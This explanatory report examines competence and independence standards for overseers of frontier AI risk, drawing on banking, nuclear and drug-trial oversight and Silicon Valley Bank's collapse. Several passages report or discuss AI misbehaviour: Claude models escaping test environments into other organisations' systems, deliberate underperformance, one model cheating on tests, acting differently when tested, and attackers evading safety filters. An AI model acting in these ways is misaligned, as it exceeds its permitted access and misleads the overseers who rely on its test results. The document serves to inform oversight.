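# Competence and conflict-of-interest standards for overseers of frontier AI risk

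## Who oversees frontier AI risk and what they decide

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An overseer of frontier AI risk is a person or body that checks AI company managers' decisions about the dangers of these models, rather than making those decisions. Company boards, board committees, trusts and outside auditors can all be overseers. Their most serious concern is catastrophic risk, which covers mass casualties, damage on a comparable scale and a lasting loss of human control over AI.

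Banks, nuclear operators and the sponsors of drug trials have long worked under rules that set out what an overseer must know and which outside ties disqualify a person. Six American companies have now promised to appoint overseers for their AI models, under an agreement that has no rules on either knowledge or outside ties.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. The agreement is voluntary and one page long. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "police yourselves" and reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the pact only "a start".

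Each company agreed to four layers of "controls and audits". The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* includes most of the wording. The first layer is a set of internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as their developers intend, both during training and after release. The second is an internal team that checks that those controls work. The third is "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended". The fourth is an "independent committee of the board of directors", which receives reports from the other three layers and must ensure that the company fixes whatever they find.

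The Accord gave no dates, but the companies agreed on some when they met officials on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Layer | By 31 December 2026 | By 31 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline | Have minimum internal standards in place |
| Internal checking team | Form the team | |
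| External auditor | Hire the auditor | |
| Independent board committee | | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance |

Neither the four layers nor the December commitments define "independent" or set out what a committee member or an auditor has to know. A company could therefore comply with the Accord while filling its committee with former employees who still own its shares, or with directors who have never read a safety test. Company law and stock-exchange rules may block some of those appointments.

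The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan points out, so a committee could hold its first meeting with no audit to read, on the same day the company's minimum standards fall due. The committee's task is narrow. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that has each committee meeting "to review its compliance with the Accord". A company complies by having controls, a team to check them and an auditor to check them again. Neither the auditor's task nor the committee's clearly includes judging whether the controls are strong enough for a model that can break into a hospital's network.

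Someone may still fill these gaps. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the government's AI task force, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for this purpose (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). That board would need its own membership rules.

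### Boards, committees, trusts and auditors

A board of directors has final authority over a company. Shareholders normally elect the board, which appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. Most directors of a large company do not work there; they meet several times a year and rely on managers for information between meetings. A board committee is a handful of directors who take on one part of the board's work, such as checking the accounts. OpenAI, for example, has a safety committee.

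A trust is a legal arrangement in which trustees hold property or powers for a stated purpose and not for their own benefit. The best-known example in AI is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can choose members of the company's board. An external auditor is an outside firm or evaluator that checks whether a company's safety controls work. In AI, auditors range from accountancy-style firms that inspect procedures to small research groups that try to get a model to behave dangerously. An auditor usually has no power to stop anything, so someone else has to act on its report.

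Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, place these bodies in a general scheme called risk governance, which settles "who does what" and "who verifies how it is done". The scheme draws on finance, aviation and nuclear power and has six parts. Senior managers make the decisions, and each risk has a named owner among them. Risk specialists, under a chief risk officer, advise and challenge those managers. A company also needs a culture in which engineers report anything odd without fear. The board oversees senior management, auditors test whether the whole system works, and the company discloses its risks, governance and accidents to outsiders.

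Only the board and the auditors in this scheme are overseers. The chief risk officer is part of management, even if they often challenge the chief executive. Campos and colleagues still want that officer to own no risks and make no risk decisions, because managers who answer for deadlines and performance will tend to favour them over safety. Overseers should not manage for the same reason, since a committee that designs a safeguard would be assessing its own work when it later judges whether the safeguard is good enough.

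The line between overseeing and managing is not always sharp. A committee that can block a release is still overseeing, because it only approves or rejects what managers propose. Once it starts choosing the release date or rewriting the test plan, it has a stake in the plan's success, and somebody else needs to check its work. In practice, a good committee will move closer to managing whenever it finds a weak plan and wants a better one.

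### The decisions at stake

The earliest decision is whether to start a large training run. Campos and colleagues argue that people could lose control of an AI system while it is still in training, and they would have companies do most of their risk work before the final run begins. Some safeguards, such as protecting a model's files from theft, take a long time to build, and at that stage companies are not yet under commercial pressure to meet a release date. An overseer who first hears of a model when it is finished is too late to influence the decision to train it or the risk work done beforehand.

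Outsiders pay more attention to a model's public release than to its use inside the company, although staff can start using a new model well before any customer sees it. In the months before the Accord, Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Mascellino notes that Meta and OpenAI also disclosed testing incidents. A committee that reviewed only releases would have had no say over those tests.

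Safeguards never remove all the danger, so somebody also has to accept the risk that remains. Campos and colleagues call the limit on acceptable risk a risk tolerance, and give the example of no more than a 10% chance per year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. When they wrote, no AI developer had set its tolerance in such terms. Companies were choosing their safeguards first, and whatever risk remained became their tolerance, though nobody had written it down. An overseer who approves a release without a stated tolerance doesn't know how much risk they are accepting.

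Changes to a company's safety policy can matter more than any single release, even though they look like paperwork. Campos and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional rule under which a company must reach a certain level of security once a model solves 60% of Cybench, a collection of hacking problems. Suppose this keeps the chance of damage on the scale of $500 million below 1% a year. Any two of the test score, the security level and the tolerated risk determine the third. If managers raise the trigger from 60% to 80% without changing the security level, the company is taking more risk, even if the policy still lists the limit as 1%. A committee that approves "technical updates" without scrutiny can therefore lose control over how much risk the company accepts.

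### What an overseer needs

Competence is the knowledge, skill and experience that a particular oversight task requires, so someone who can judge a security plan may be unable to judge a biology experiment.

Independence is freedom from ties to management or owners that could sway an overseer's judgement. A conflict of interest is broader. It is a second interest or duty that creates a risk of biased judgement, whether or not bias occurs. The debate over the Accord offers a mild example. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and stands to gain if the answer is "accredited firms". This conflict gives readers a reason to check the argument more carefully, though it does not make the argument wrong. Fortune disclosed the conflict at the top of the article.

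Information rights are enforceable entitlements to see documents and data, speak to staff, and commission outside work. An overseer needs them even in an honest company. Campos and colleagues describe how each layer of management below the board has an incentive to pass good news upwards, so that those at the top receive only a small fraction of the information that bears on the risk.

American company law already contains a weak version of these ideas. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects alongside shareholders' financial interests. Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026) explains that Delaware law protects a director's balancing decision if, among other conditions, it is "informed" and "disinterested". In July 2026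 a Delaware court relied on that protection to dismiss a suit by shareholders of a lending company. But "informed" is a lower standard than competent, because directors can generally rely in good faith on an expert's report that they couldn't have critiqued themselves.

An invented case shows why an overseer needs competence, independence, freedom from conflicts and information rights. A company wants to release a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Its main safeguard is a filter that blocks requests for help with break-ins, and in testing the filter stopped 98% of them. But the engineers tested the filter on the same requests they had used to build it, so the figure is weak evidence of how well it will block new ones. The chair of the board committee must approve or refuse the release.

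If she lacks only competence, she reads the full test report, including the page on where the requests came from, but misses the flaw and thinks 98% is excellent. If she has the expertise but the chief executive is an old business partner whose support she needs to keep her seat, she sees the flaw, mentions it gently and accepts a promise that the team will look into it after launch. She might instead owe the company nothing but advise a security firm whose new product depends on the model coming out on time, and so persuade herself that the flaw is minor. Even if she is expert and free of every tie, she may receive only a two-page summary that gives the 98% and nothing about the test. When she asks for the details, managers reply that they are confidential, and she has no right to insist.

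In all four versions, the model is released with a filter that nobody has properly tested. Only the chair who lacks competence does not suspect that anything is missing, so her failure is the hardest for the committee itself to notice.

### Why banking, nuclear power and drug trials

In banking, nuclear power and drug trials, people outside day-to-day management judge technical risks that others have reason to take, and much of the harm from a mistake falls on depositors, neighbours or patients. All three fields have rules on who is fit to judge. Banking supervisors apply a fit and proper test, which checks a director's skill, honesty, available time and independence. Nuclear operators have safety committees separate from the people who run the plant. Drug trials have data monitoring committees, outside groups that review results as they accumulate and advise whether to continue the trial.

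The comparisons are imperfect, mainly because the fields differ in how well they can measure harm. A bank's losses are measured in money, and supervisors prescribe how much capital it must hold against them. A data monitoring committee can compare deaths among patients on the new drug with deaths in the control group. Nuclear power is closer to AI, because nobody can wait for a series of meltdowns and take an average. Nuclear engineers instead trace possible accidents forwards from a first fault and backwards from a final failure, and estimate the probability of each path. Campos and colleagues want AI companies to adopt the same method, but concede that it is still difficult to link a model's test scores to a probability of harm. Nuclear engineers can use failure records for pumps and valves, but there is no equally reliable data on how a new model will behave.

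Overseers in the older fields are backed by a licensing authority. A regulator can withdraw a bank's or a reactor's licence, and a company cannot sell a new drug until a regulator approves it, even if the trial's committee is satisfied. Regulators also tend to decide how much risk is tolerable. Campos and colleagues note, for example, that the Federal Aviation Administration limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino observes, and no signatory needs a licence under it to train or release a model. A board committee at an AI company may therefore both decide how much risk is tolerable and be the last check before release, which is a reason to hold its members to higher standards than bank directors.

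AI also changes faster than nuclear power, drug development or banking. A reactor design stays in use for decades, and a drug trial follows a protocol that its sponsor writes before the first patient enrols. Banks invent new products more often, but their directors can still draw on long experience of loans going bad. An AI model can become more capable after training, when somebody connects it to better tools or finds a better way to prompt it, which is why Campos and colleagues want companies to repeat their tests during deployment. Rules about financial ties should apply to AI fairly well, since a large shareholding gives a director the same reason for leniency in any industry. Rules about competence will need more rewriting, because twenty years of work with reactors qualifies someone to judge a reactor, while much of what an AI specialist learned even five years ago concerns systems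 that no company would now call frontier.

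## Competence rules for banks, nuclear plants and drug trials

Under EU banking law, each director must pass a competence test, and so must the board as a whole. US banking law requires a large bank to put one experienced person on its risk committee. In nuclear power and drug trials, the rules focus on which disciplines a committee must cover.

### European banks

The main European rule is Article 91 of the Capital Requirements Directive. The European Parliament and Council rewrote it in *Directive (EU) 2024/1619* (2024), and EU countries had to apply the new text from 11 January 2026. It covers a bank's "management body", meaning the executives and the outside directors who supervise them.

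Article 91, in the wording published by the Council of the EU, requires each member of a bank's board to have "sufficient knowledge, skills and experience" for their duties. The board as a whole must have "adequate collective knowledge, skills and experience" to understand what the bank does, the risks it faces and the effects it has on others, in the short, medium and long term. Its members must also bring a broad range of experience. The article names no degrees, professions or years of service. The same wording applies to the boards of a large savings bank and a global investment bank, and each has to work out what "sufficient" means for its own business.

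Joint guidelines from the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Securities and Markets Authority add some detail, and the version the EBA lists as in force dates from 2021. Better Regulation's *Adequate knowledge, skills and experience* (2021) reproduces the central passage, under which every board member should have an up-to-date understanding of the bank's business and risks, including areas for which a member is "not directly responsible" but shares accountability with the rest of the board. A retail banker on the board therefore cannot leave derivatives entirely to a colleague who used to trade them. She doesn't have to be able to price a derivative, but she has to follow the argument when the former trader raises an objection. This is close to technical literacy, the ability to question technical evidence and see its limits without being able to produce it.

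EBA (2026) opened a consultation on revised guidelines in February and took comments until 25 May. The draft keeps the individual and collective tests. The EBA says supervisors should also assess the finance chief and the heads of internal control functions at large banks, because directors get much of their information from them.

The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, has gone further towards a checklist. Its *Guide to fit and proper assessments* (2021) covers experience, reputation, conflicts of interest, time commitment and the suitability of the board as a whole. The ECB presumes that an outside director knows enough after three recent years in relevant senior posts, and it looks for ten years from a chair. Candidates who fall short can still pass, but the ECB examines them more closely and the bank has to make a case for them, for example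 that the board lacks their specialism and that training will cover what they don't know. Without that exception, a bank would struggle to appoint a good cybersecurity specialist, because few have run part of a bank.

The ECB's guide spends about twice as many pages on time commitment as on experience. Article 91 requires every board member to commit "sufficient time", and at significant banks it also caps the number of seats a person may hold. A director may combine one executive post with two outside directorships, or hold four outside directorships. Several seats within one corporate group count as one, seats at charities and other non-commercial bodies don't count, and the supervisor may allow one extra. The cap is easier to check than "sufficient time" because a supervisor can count seats, though a director who uses every exception could still be very busy.

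Banks must also pay for the induction and training of their directors. The two subjects Article 91 names for that training are information technology risk and environmental, social and governance risk. Lawmakers did not require boards to recruit an expert in either, evidently because they thought existing directors could learn enough. That is plausible for a general understanding of cyberattacks, but less so for judging whether a particular defence would stop one.

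A bank must assess its directors before they start and periodically afterwards, and it must reassess them whenever new facts cast doubt on their suitability. Supervisors need not repeat their own assessment when a director's term is renewed, unless relevant information has changed. This works tolerably well where knowledge goes out of date slowly, but in a fast-moving field a director can become less competent without any new fact about them emerging.

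### One expert at large American banks

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk-management and risk committee requirements* (2023) applies to American companies that own banks and have average assets of $100 billion or more. Each must have a board risk committee that meets at least quarterly and includes at least one member with experience in "identifying, assessing, and managing risk exposures of large, complex financial firms". The rule does not require any other member to have particular knowledge, though the chair must be independent. The Code uses the same phrase for the American risk committees of foreign banks.

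The company's chief risk officer must have the same kind of experience, so both the officer and the expert director on the committee that reviews the officer's quarterly reports should have seen how a big bank goes wrong. If the officer plays down a problem, the director has some chance of noticing.

A rule like this is easy to follow and check, and it leaves the other seats free for people with different backgrounds. But it doesn't specify how many years of experience the expert needs, how senior they must have been or which risks they must have managed. Someone who spent a career predicting which credit-card customers would default could qualify without ever having managed a bond portfolio.

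Regulators have found it hard to define the required expertise more precisely. In 2023 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed a similar one-expert requirement for banks with assets of $10 billion or more. The expert would have needed experience of a firm "commensurate with" the bank's size, business model, complexity and risk profile. Bank Director's *What's a Risk Expert?* said that this "doesn't exactly nail it down" and that a community bank with plain loans and deposits may not need such a person. The agency withdrew the proposal in 2025.

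### Nuclear review committees

American nuclear operators often call their safety committees off-site review committees. The model for their membership was ANSI N18.7, an industry standard from 1976. Under that standard, reviewers must collectively be able to deal with problems in:

- plant operations and nuclear engineering
- chemistry, radiochemistry and metallurgy
- instrumentation and control
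- radiological safety
- mechanical and electrical engineering
- quality assurance

One person may cover more than one field, so a committee doesn't need a separate member for each.

Operators put lists of this kind into their technical specifications, the part of a reactor's licence that also sets its operating limits. They commonly set minimum qualifications for each member, such as a degree in engineering or physical science (or equivalent experience) and five years of technical work. A companion standard, ANSI/ANS-3.1, covers the qualifications of nuclear plant personnel more generally. Since the 1990s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has let operators move the committee rules from the licence to their quality assurance programmes, so the wording now varies by plant.

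The list forces an operator to consider failures that its most obvious experts might miss. Five excellent reactor physicists would fail the test, because none of them could judge a corroding weld. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, down to a thin inner lining. This was a problem for chemists and metallurgists, but the corrosion had gone on for years even though Davis-Besse had the usual kind of review board. A committee with the right experts may still not receive the right evidence or act on it.

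British nuclear regulators derive competence requirements from the job rather than from a standard list. Licence Condition 12, which applies to every licensed nuclear site, allows only a "suitably qualified and experienced person" (SQEP, pronounced "squep" in the industry) to carry out work that could affect safety. The term doesn't specify a fixed number of years of experience. The operator works out what each role demands and must show that the person in the role meets those demands. For example, an excellent welder may not be qualified to approve a change to the cooling system.

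Licence Condition 13 sets similar requirements for the nuclear safety committee. The operator must appoint at least seven members, including someone independent of its operations, and five must attend for a meeting to count. The members' qualifications, current posts and past experience must together equip the committee to consider any matter likely to come before it and to give authoritative advice, but this condition does not list disciplines either. The operator must also send the regulator details of each member's qualifications and experience.

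Requiring a committee to be able to give authoritative advice ties competence to the committee's agenda. If an operator starts to decommission an old reactor, its committee will face new questions about waste and demolition, and its existing members may no longer have enough expertise. An American-style list of qualifications would have to be amended to require the new expertise. But a list is easier to check, because reasonable people can disagree about whether seven members' CVs add up to authoritative advice.

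### Data monitoring committees

In 2006, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance on who should sit on a data monitoring committee. Most committees have clinicians from the relevant specialties and at least one biostatistician who knows how to analyse interim trial results. A risky trial may also need a medical ethicist, and some committees include a toxicologist, a pharmacologist or someone who can represent patients. A committee of three can be enough. In February 2024, the FDA published a draft replacement that keeps clinicians and a biostatistician as the core members.

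The committee includes a biostatistician because repeated looks at a trial's data can mislead even people who are good with numbers, and an experienced heart surgeon may never have needed to learn why. If a drug has no effect, a single test at the usual 5% level still has a 5% chance of finding a difference. If the committee runs that test at five evenly spaced points in the trial and stops at the first positive result, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14%. With ten looks, it is about 19%. Statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each look, especially the early ones.

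Statistics won't settle everything, however, and statisticians and medical specialists can each see things the other would miss. If six patients on the new drug and two in the control group develop liver trouble, the numbers are too small to prove much. But a liver specialist might recognise a pattern of injury caused by drugs rather than viruses, and recommend a pause.

The FDA sets no minimum number of years of experience, but it wants at least some members to have served on such a committee before. It considers this particularly important for the statistician if there is only one. Nobody else on the committee can catch that person's mistakes. American banking rules leave risk committees with the same weakness, since a lone expert may have no colleague able to check their judgement.

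The international standard for running trials, ICH E6(R3), was finalized in January 2025 and is much less specific on this point. People involved in a trial should have the education, training and experience for their tasks, and the sponsor largely decides what that means for a monitoring committee.

### Individual and collective tests

| Rule | Who has to pass | Named disciplines | Minimum experience | Renewal |
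|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU banks | Each director and the whole board | None for recruitment; training must include technology risk and environmental, social and governance risk | None in Article 91; the ECB presumes three years is enough for an outside director and ten for a chair | Periodic, and when new facts emerge |
| Large US banks | One member of the risk committee | Risk management at large, complex financial firms | Some, but no number of years | None set for the expert |
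| US nuclear review committees | The committee, usually with a minimum for each member | Yes, from metallurgy to quality assurance | Commonly a degree or equivalent and five years | No fixed retest for members |
| UK nuclear safety committees | The committee as a whole | None; depends on what the committee will have to consider | None | Continuing duty on the operator |
| Drug trial monitoring committees | Mainly the committee as a whole | Relevant clinical specialties and biostatistics | None, but some members should have served before | New committee for a new trial, in most cases |

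An individual test keeps out directors who contribute nothing and vote with the chief executive. If it is too demanding, it also keeps out specialists, such as a leading biostatistician who knows little about heart disease or a metallurgist who has never operated a reactor. Members who all meet the same standard can also share blind spots, since they probably gained their experience in similar jobs.

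Collective competence solves that problem because no member has to know every subject. But a committee is collectively competent only if its members use one another's knowledge. The metallurgist might miss the meeting where the weld is discussed, since Britain's rule that five of seven members must attend doesn't guarantee that she will be one of them. Or she might attend and object, but be outvoted by six people who didn't understand her objection. In either case, a nomination committee could still mark metallurgy as covered in its list of members' skills.

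The European guidelines offer the most sensible answer. Each director must understand the shared risks well enough to follow a specialist's objection, and the board as a whole must have enough expertise for someone to raise one. The nuclear standards and the FDA specify which specialists are required, but the European guidelines don't. The two approaches are easy to combine, because one sets a minimum for every member and the other lists the disciplines the group must include.

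The previous section's invented example of a badly tested filter shows why both parts are useful. A specialist in testing would spot the flaw at once, but without enough technical literacy to follow the objection, the other members might dismiss it as one expert's fussiness.

### Silicon Valley Bank

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) on 10 March 2023 was a hard test of the one-expert rule. The bank served technology start-ups and the venture capital funds that invest in them. Its assets grew from $71 billion to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021, according to *Key Takeaways*, the Federal Reserve's summary of its April 2023 review of the collapse. SVB put much of the new money into bonds that would not mature for years. The Federal Reserve's inspector general reported that about 94% of the deposits exceeded the limit for government insurance (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023). Those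 depositors had good reason to withdraw their money if they became nervous. And if interest rates rose, the bonds would lose value just when SVB might have to sell them.

Few of SVB's directors had worked on such problems. *SVB and Lehman Brothers*, a comparison of the two bank failures by the governance consultancy Sodali, reports that only three of the 12 had any banking experience. The others included a venture capitalist, the head of the online education company Coursera and a former senior official at the US Treasury. Several knew SVB's customers well, but that is different from knowing how the bank could run out of cash.

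On 31 May 2022, examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2023) and California's bank regulator told the board of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) that its lack of members with "relevant large financial institution risk management experience" had hindered oversight. Their letter, which became public after the bank collapsed, said that SVB did not recruit directors for the mix of skills that a bank of its new size required. It also said that directors had not "sufficiently challenged management" about the risk information they received, and that the risk committee had held no private sessions with the chief risk officer. The examiners gave the board until the end of August to plan better recruiting criteria and a training programme for directors.

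#### What went unchallenged

SVB measured the danger from interest rates in two ways. One measure estimated how a change in rates would affect the bank's interest income over the next year. The other, the economic value of equity, compares what all the bank's assets and liabilities are worth today:

economic value of equity = present value of assets − present value of liabilities

By the income measure, SVB appeared likely to profit from higher rates. But the value measure had been breaching the bank's own limits on and off since 2017, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's review, so higher rates could do serious damage in the longer term.

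The board's statement of how much risk SVB should take included only the income measure, and applied it only to a gradual fall in rates of one percentage point. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, the most detailed part of the review on these failings, found no evidence that the full board knew about the breaches of the value limit, although the board's risk committee did receive reports of them. This is the best evidence for the one-expert rule, because the reports reached the committee on which the expert is supposed to sit.

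In April 2022 managers responded to the breaches by lengthening the time they assumed depositors would leave their money in the bank. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why that helped. A bank owns bonds worth $100 and owes its depositors $90, so its equity is $10. Rates rise by one percentage point, and the bonds lose about 5%, or $5. The present value of the deposits falls too, because repaying a debt later at the old, low rate is now less of a burden. If the deposits stay for two years on average, their value falls by about 2%, or $1.80, and equity drops by $3.20. If the bank assumes they will stay for four years, their value falls by $3.60, and the drop in equity more than halves on paper to $1.40, even though the bank owns the same bonds.

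A director who had managed this kind of risk would have asked how SVB knew that its depositors would stay. The Federal Reserve found SVB's new assumption that they would poorly supported, because much of the money had arrived recently, the bank had little history to go on and the customers were unusual. Rising rates also gave depositors a reason to move their cash somewhere that paid interest.

Managers began removing SVB's hedges, the contracts that protected its income if interest rates rose, because they were more worried about rates falling. The hedges were gone by July 2022, and rates kept rising. The inspector general's figures imply that unrealised losses on the bank's bonds grew from about $1.6 billion at the end of 2021 to $17.7 billion a year later.

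Much the same happened with cash. From July 2022 SVB repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could survive a wave of withdrawals. At the end of August the test for a 30-day crisis showed a shortfall of roughly $18 billion. In October managers changed two of the assumptions, which cut the cash requirement by about $13 billion. They did not properly inform the board of the problem until November.

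#### The missing risk officer

SVB had no acting chief risk officer for much of 2022. Its managers and supervisors had both concluded that Laura Izurieta, who held the post, lacked the experience for so large a bank. She stopped performing the role in April, and Kim Olson took over in December, according to Bloomberg Law's *SVB’s Lack of Risk Officer Emerges as Focus for Fed, Lawyers* (2023). A committee of senior risk staff covered the gap, but many of its members were new.

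SVB's months without a chief risk officer were less unusual than they sound. Clifford Rossi told ThinkAdvisor (*SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months*, 2023) that the job of chief risk officer at Citigroup's consumer lending business had been vacant for eight months before he took it in 2007. He was also struck by the apparent lack of risk expertise on the committee that SVB's risk officer reported to. SVB had neither a strong committee, which can manage for a while without a strong risk officer, nor a strong officer, who can educate a weak committee.

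The Federal Reserve could have cited SVB for breaking the rule on chief risk officers, but supervisors decided against it because the bank was looking for a replacement. The review does not discuss whether the risk committee also broke the rule that it must include an expert.

#### Whether one expert would have been enough

On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked for another $100 billion the day after that. The bank failed just over nine months after the examiners' letter about its board.

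A single expert on the risk committee would have had several chances to change the outcome. The breaches of the value limit were in the committee's papers, and the new assumption about deposits should have looked suspicious to anyone who had worked with such models. An experienced risk manager is very unlikely to have read those papers for years without asking for action.

A lone expert on the board who raised the question might still have been overruled. The full board put short-term profit ahead of risk management, and executives' bonuses depended on earnings and share returns, with no adjustment for risk. One director told supervisors in 2022 that controls always lag growth. The expert would have had to persuade these colleagues to give up income in a record year because of a measure they had left out of their own risk statement. That would have been far easier if the other directors had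 met something like the European standard and understood the risks they were jointly responsible for.

Thomas King, a former head of Barclays' investment bank, joined SVB's board in September 2022. By then SVB had large losses on its bonds and no longer had its hedges, so his appointment is little evidence of what an expert could have achieved in 2020.

The rule itself can take effect too late. A bank has more than a year to comply after its average assets reach $100 billion. The enhanced standards that contain the rule did not apply to SVB until July 2022, and it had bought most of its bonds by the end of 2021. A size threshold spares small banks an expense they may not need, but a company that triples in size in two years can take its worst risks before it is required to have an expert.

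The supervisors also had a competence problem. Until 2021, SVB's examiners generally came from teams that dealt with smaller banks, and the Federal Reserve concedes that they may have had less experience with a firm so large and complex. A single examiner reviewed interest-rate risk and the bond portfolio, and sometimes liquidity and the bank's models too, within two or three weeks. Supervisors rated SVB's management as satisfactory every year from 2017 to 2021, partly because the bank was so profitable.

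## What overseers need to understand about frontier AI

Silicon Valley Bank's risk committee failed to act on warning signs in its papers. AI overseers will also work mainly from papers, so those papers are a good guide to what they need to know. Before a release, an overseer should see an evaluation of what the model can do, tests of its safeguards, evidence on whether it behaves as its developers intend, an assessment of the company's security, and an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. These documents can mislead a reader even when every figure in them is correct.

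### Capability evaluations

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, usually by setting it tasks in a dangerous field such as hacking or virology. Success is strong evidence of ability, but failure is weaker evidence of inability, because the testers may have given poor instructions, stopped too early or withheld a tool that a criminal would have.

The model may also have underperformed on purpose. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, checked for this when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before release. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning suggested that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, but found many cases of cheating. METR also had OpenAI answer a checklist designed to reveal whether the results could be misleading.

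Overall scores on old tests can also hide important gains. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks in biology benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) are no longer informative. Recent gains came mostly on difficult tasks that may matter for real-world risk. Suppose a model solves all 90 easy tasks in a benchmark but only one of the ten hard ones, and its successor solves all the easy tasks and six hard ones. The overall score rises only from 91% to 96%, while the score on the hard tasks rises from 10% to 60%.

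Even a well-chosen score doesn't measure harm. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers measure uplift, which is how much a model adds to a user's ability to do harm. Testers could let one group of novices use the model and another use only a search engine, then give both groups the same harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. If 30% of the first group and 28% of the second succeed, the model has added little.

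Planned tests also cover only the dangers that somebody thought of, so Campos and colleagues want testers to search for new ones without a fixed list. Their example is a model that learned little dangerous biology in training but can pick it up from long documents a user supplies.

An overseer can uncover many of these weaknesses by asking testers what would have raised the score. Good testers can name improvements such as better tools, more attempts or extra training on the task. Testers who can't name any probably didn't try very hard to get a high score.

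### Safeguard tests and the rule of three

To test a safeguard such as a filter, a company sends it dangerous requests and counts how many get through. If it sends 300 and none gets through, the test can't establish that the failure rate is zero, though managers may report it as zero.

If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of 300 clean results is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest failure rate that the company can't rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

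(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.01

A filter that fails 1% of the time would still pass all 300 tests about once in every 20 attempts. Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate the upper limit on the failure rate, which is about 3/*n* after *n* tests without a failure. If users then send ten million similar requests, a 1% rate means 100,000 failures. The real number may be far lower, but 300 tests can't show that. To bring the limit down to one in a million, a company would need about three million tests without a failure.

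The calculation also depends on how the company ran the tests. If it reworded each of 30 requests ten times, it may have little more than 30 independent tests, which puts the limit near 10%. If the software that scores the answers misses half the failures, the limit doubles.

The bound doesn't hold for determined misuse, because attackers don't choose their requests at random. Even if every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 300 times would have a 95% chance of getting through at least once. Real attackers do better, since they learn from each refusal. Once they find wording that works, they can reuse it and post it online, and the model's failure rate on that wording may be close to 100%.

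Unfamiliar use can invalidate the bound even without an attacker. Testers might write all 300 requests as single questions, while customers connect the model to software that splits a task into 50 innocent-looking steps. If one request in 100 is of this new kind and the filter misses half of them, ten million requests will produce 50,000 failures, even if the filter works perfectly on the kind of request the company tested.

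An overseer should ask where the test requests came from and how long skilled people spent trying to beat the filter. The first question would have exposed the flaw in the earlier example of a hypothetical filter that stopped 98% of requests.

### Evidence on alignment

An aligned model does what its developers intend, even when nobody is checking. Companies look for evidence of alignment by inventing situations where the model could gain from lying or breaking a rule, by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, and by monitoring it while staff use it. Bad behaviour in any of these settings is informative, but good behaviour is harder to interpret because a model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently elsewhere.

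A model's written reasoning is useful to overseers only if the model needs to write it down to complete the task. Ward, Gould and Woodruff estimate in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the length of task models can complete without written reasoning has doubled roughly every year. As that length grows, a written record with no signs of trouble will be less reassuring.

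The overseer should ask whether a company's safety test results would look different if the model behaved well only when it recognised a test. If not, the company has learned little about how the model behaves in ordinary use. The company could learn more by deliberately training a model to misbehave and checking whether its tests detect the misbehaviour.

### Security assessments

Safeguards work only on copies of a model that the company controls. Anyone who steals the weights, the files that contain the trained model, can run it without filters and retrain it to stop refusing requests.

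A security assessment often combines an audit of the company's controls with a penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break in. Both can be narrower than they sound. The audit might cover the office network but not the computers that store the model weights. The specialists might have two weeks and a contract that forbids bribing employees, while a foreign intelligence service could spend a year on the attack and use bribery.

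AI agents now write code and use passwords inside the companies that build them. After Anthropic's testing incidents, a security assessment that covers only human intruders is incomplete. Overseers should ask the security team which attackers, human or AI, could still succeed, and treat "none" as a sign that the team has misunderstood the question or not thought enough about it.

### The argument that the risk is acceptable

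The last document should be what engineers call a safety case, an argument that connects all this evidence to the company's risk tolerance. Campos and colleagues would base it on scenarios whose steps experts can quantify. For instance, a panel might estimate which hacking task a model would have to solve before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by ten percentage points.

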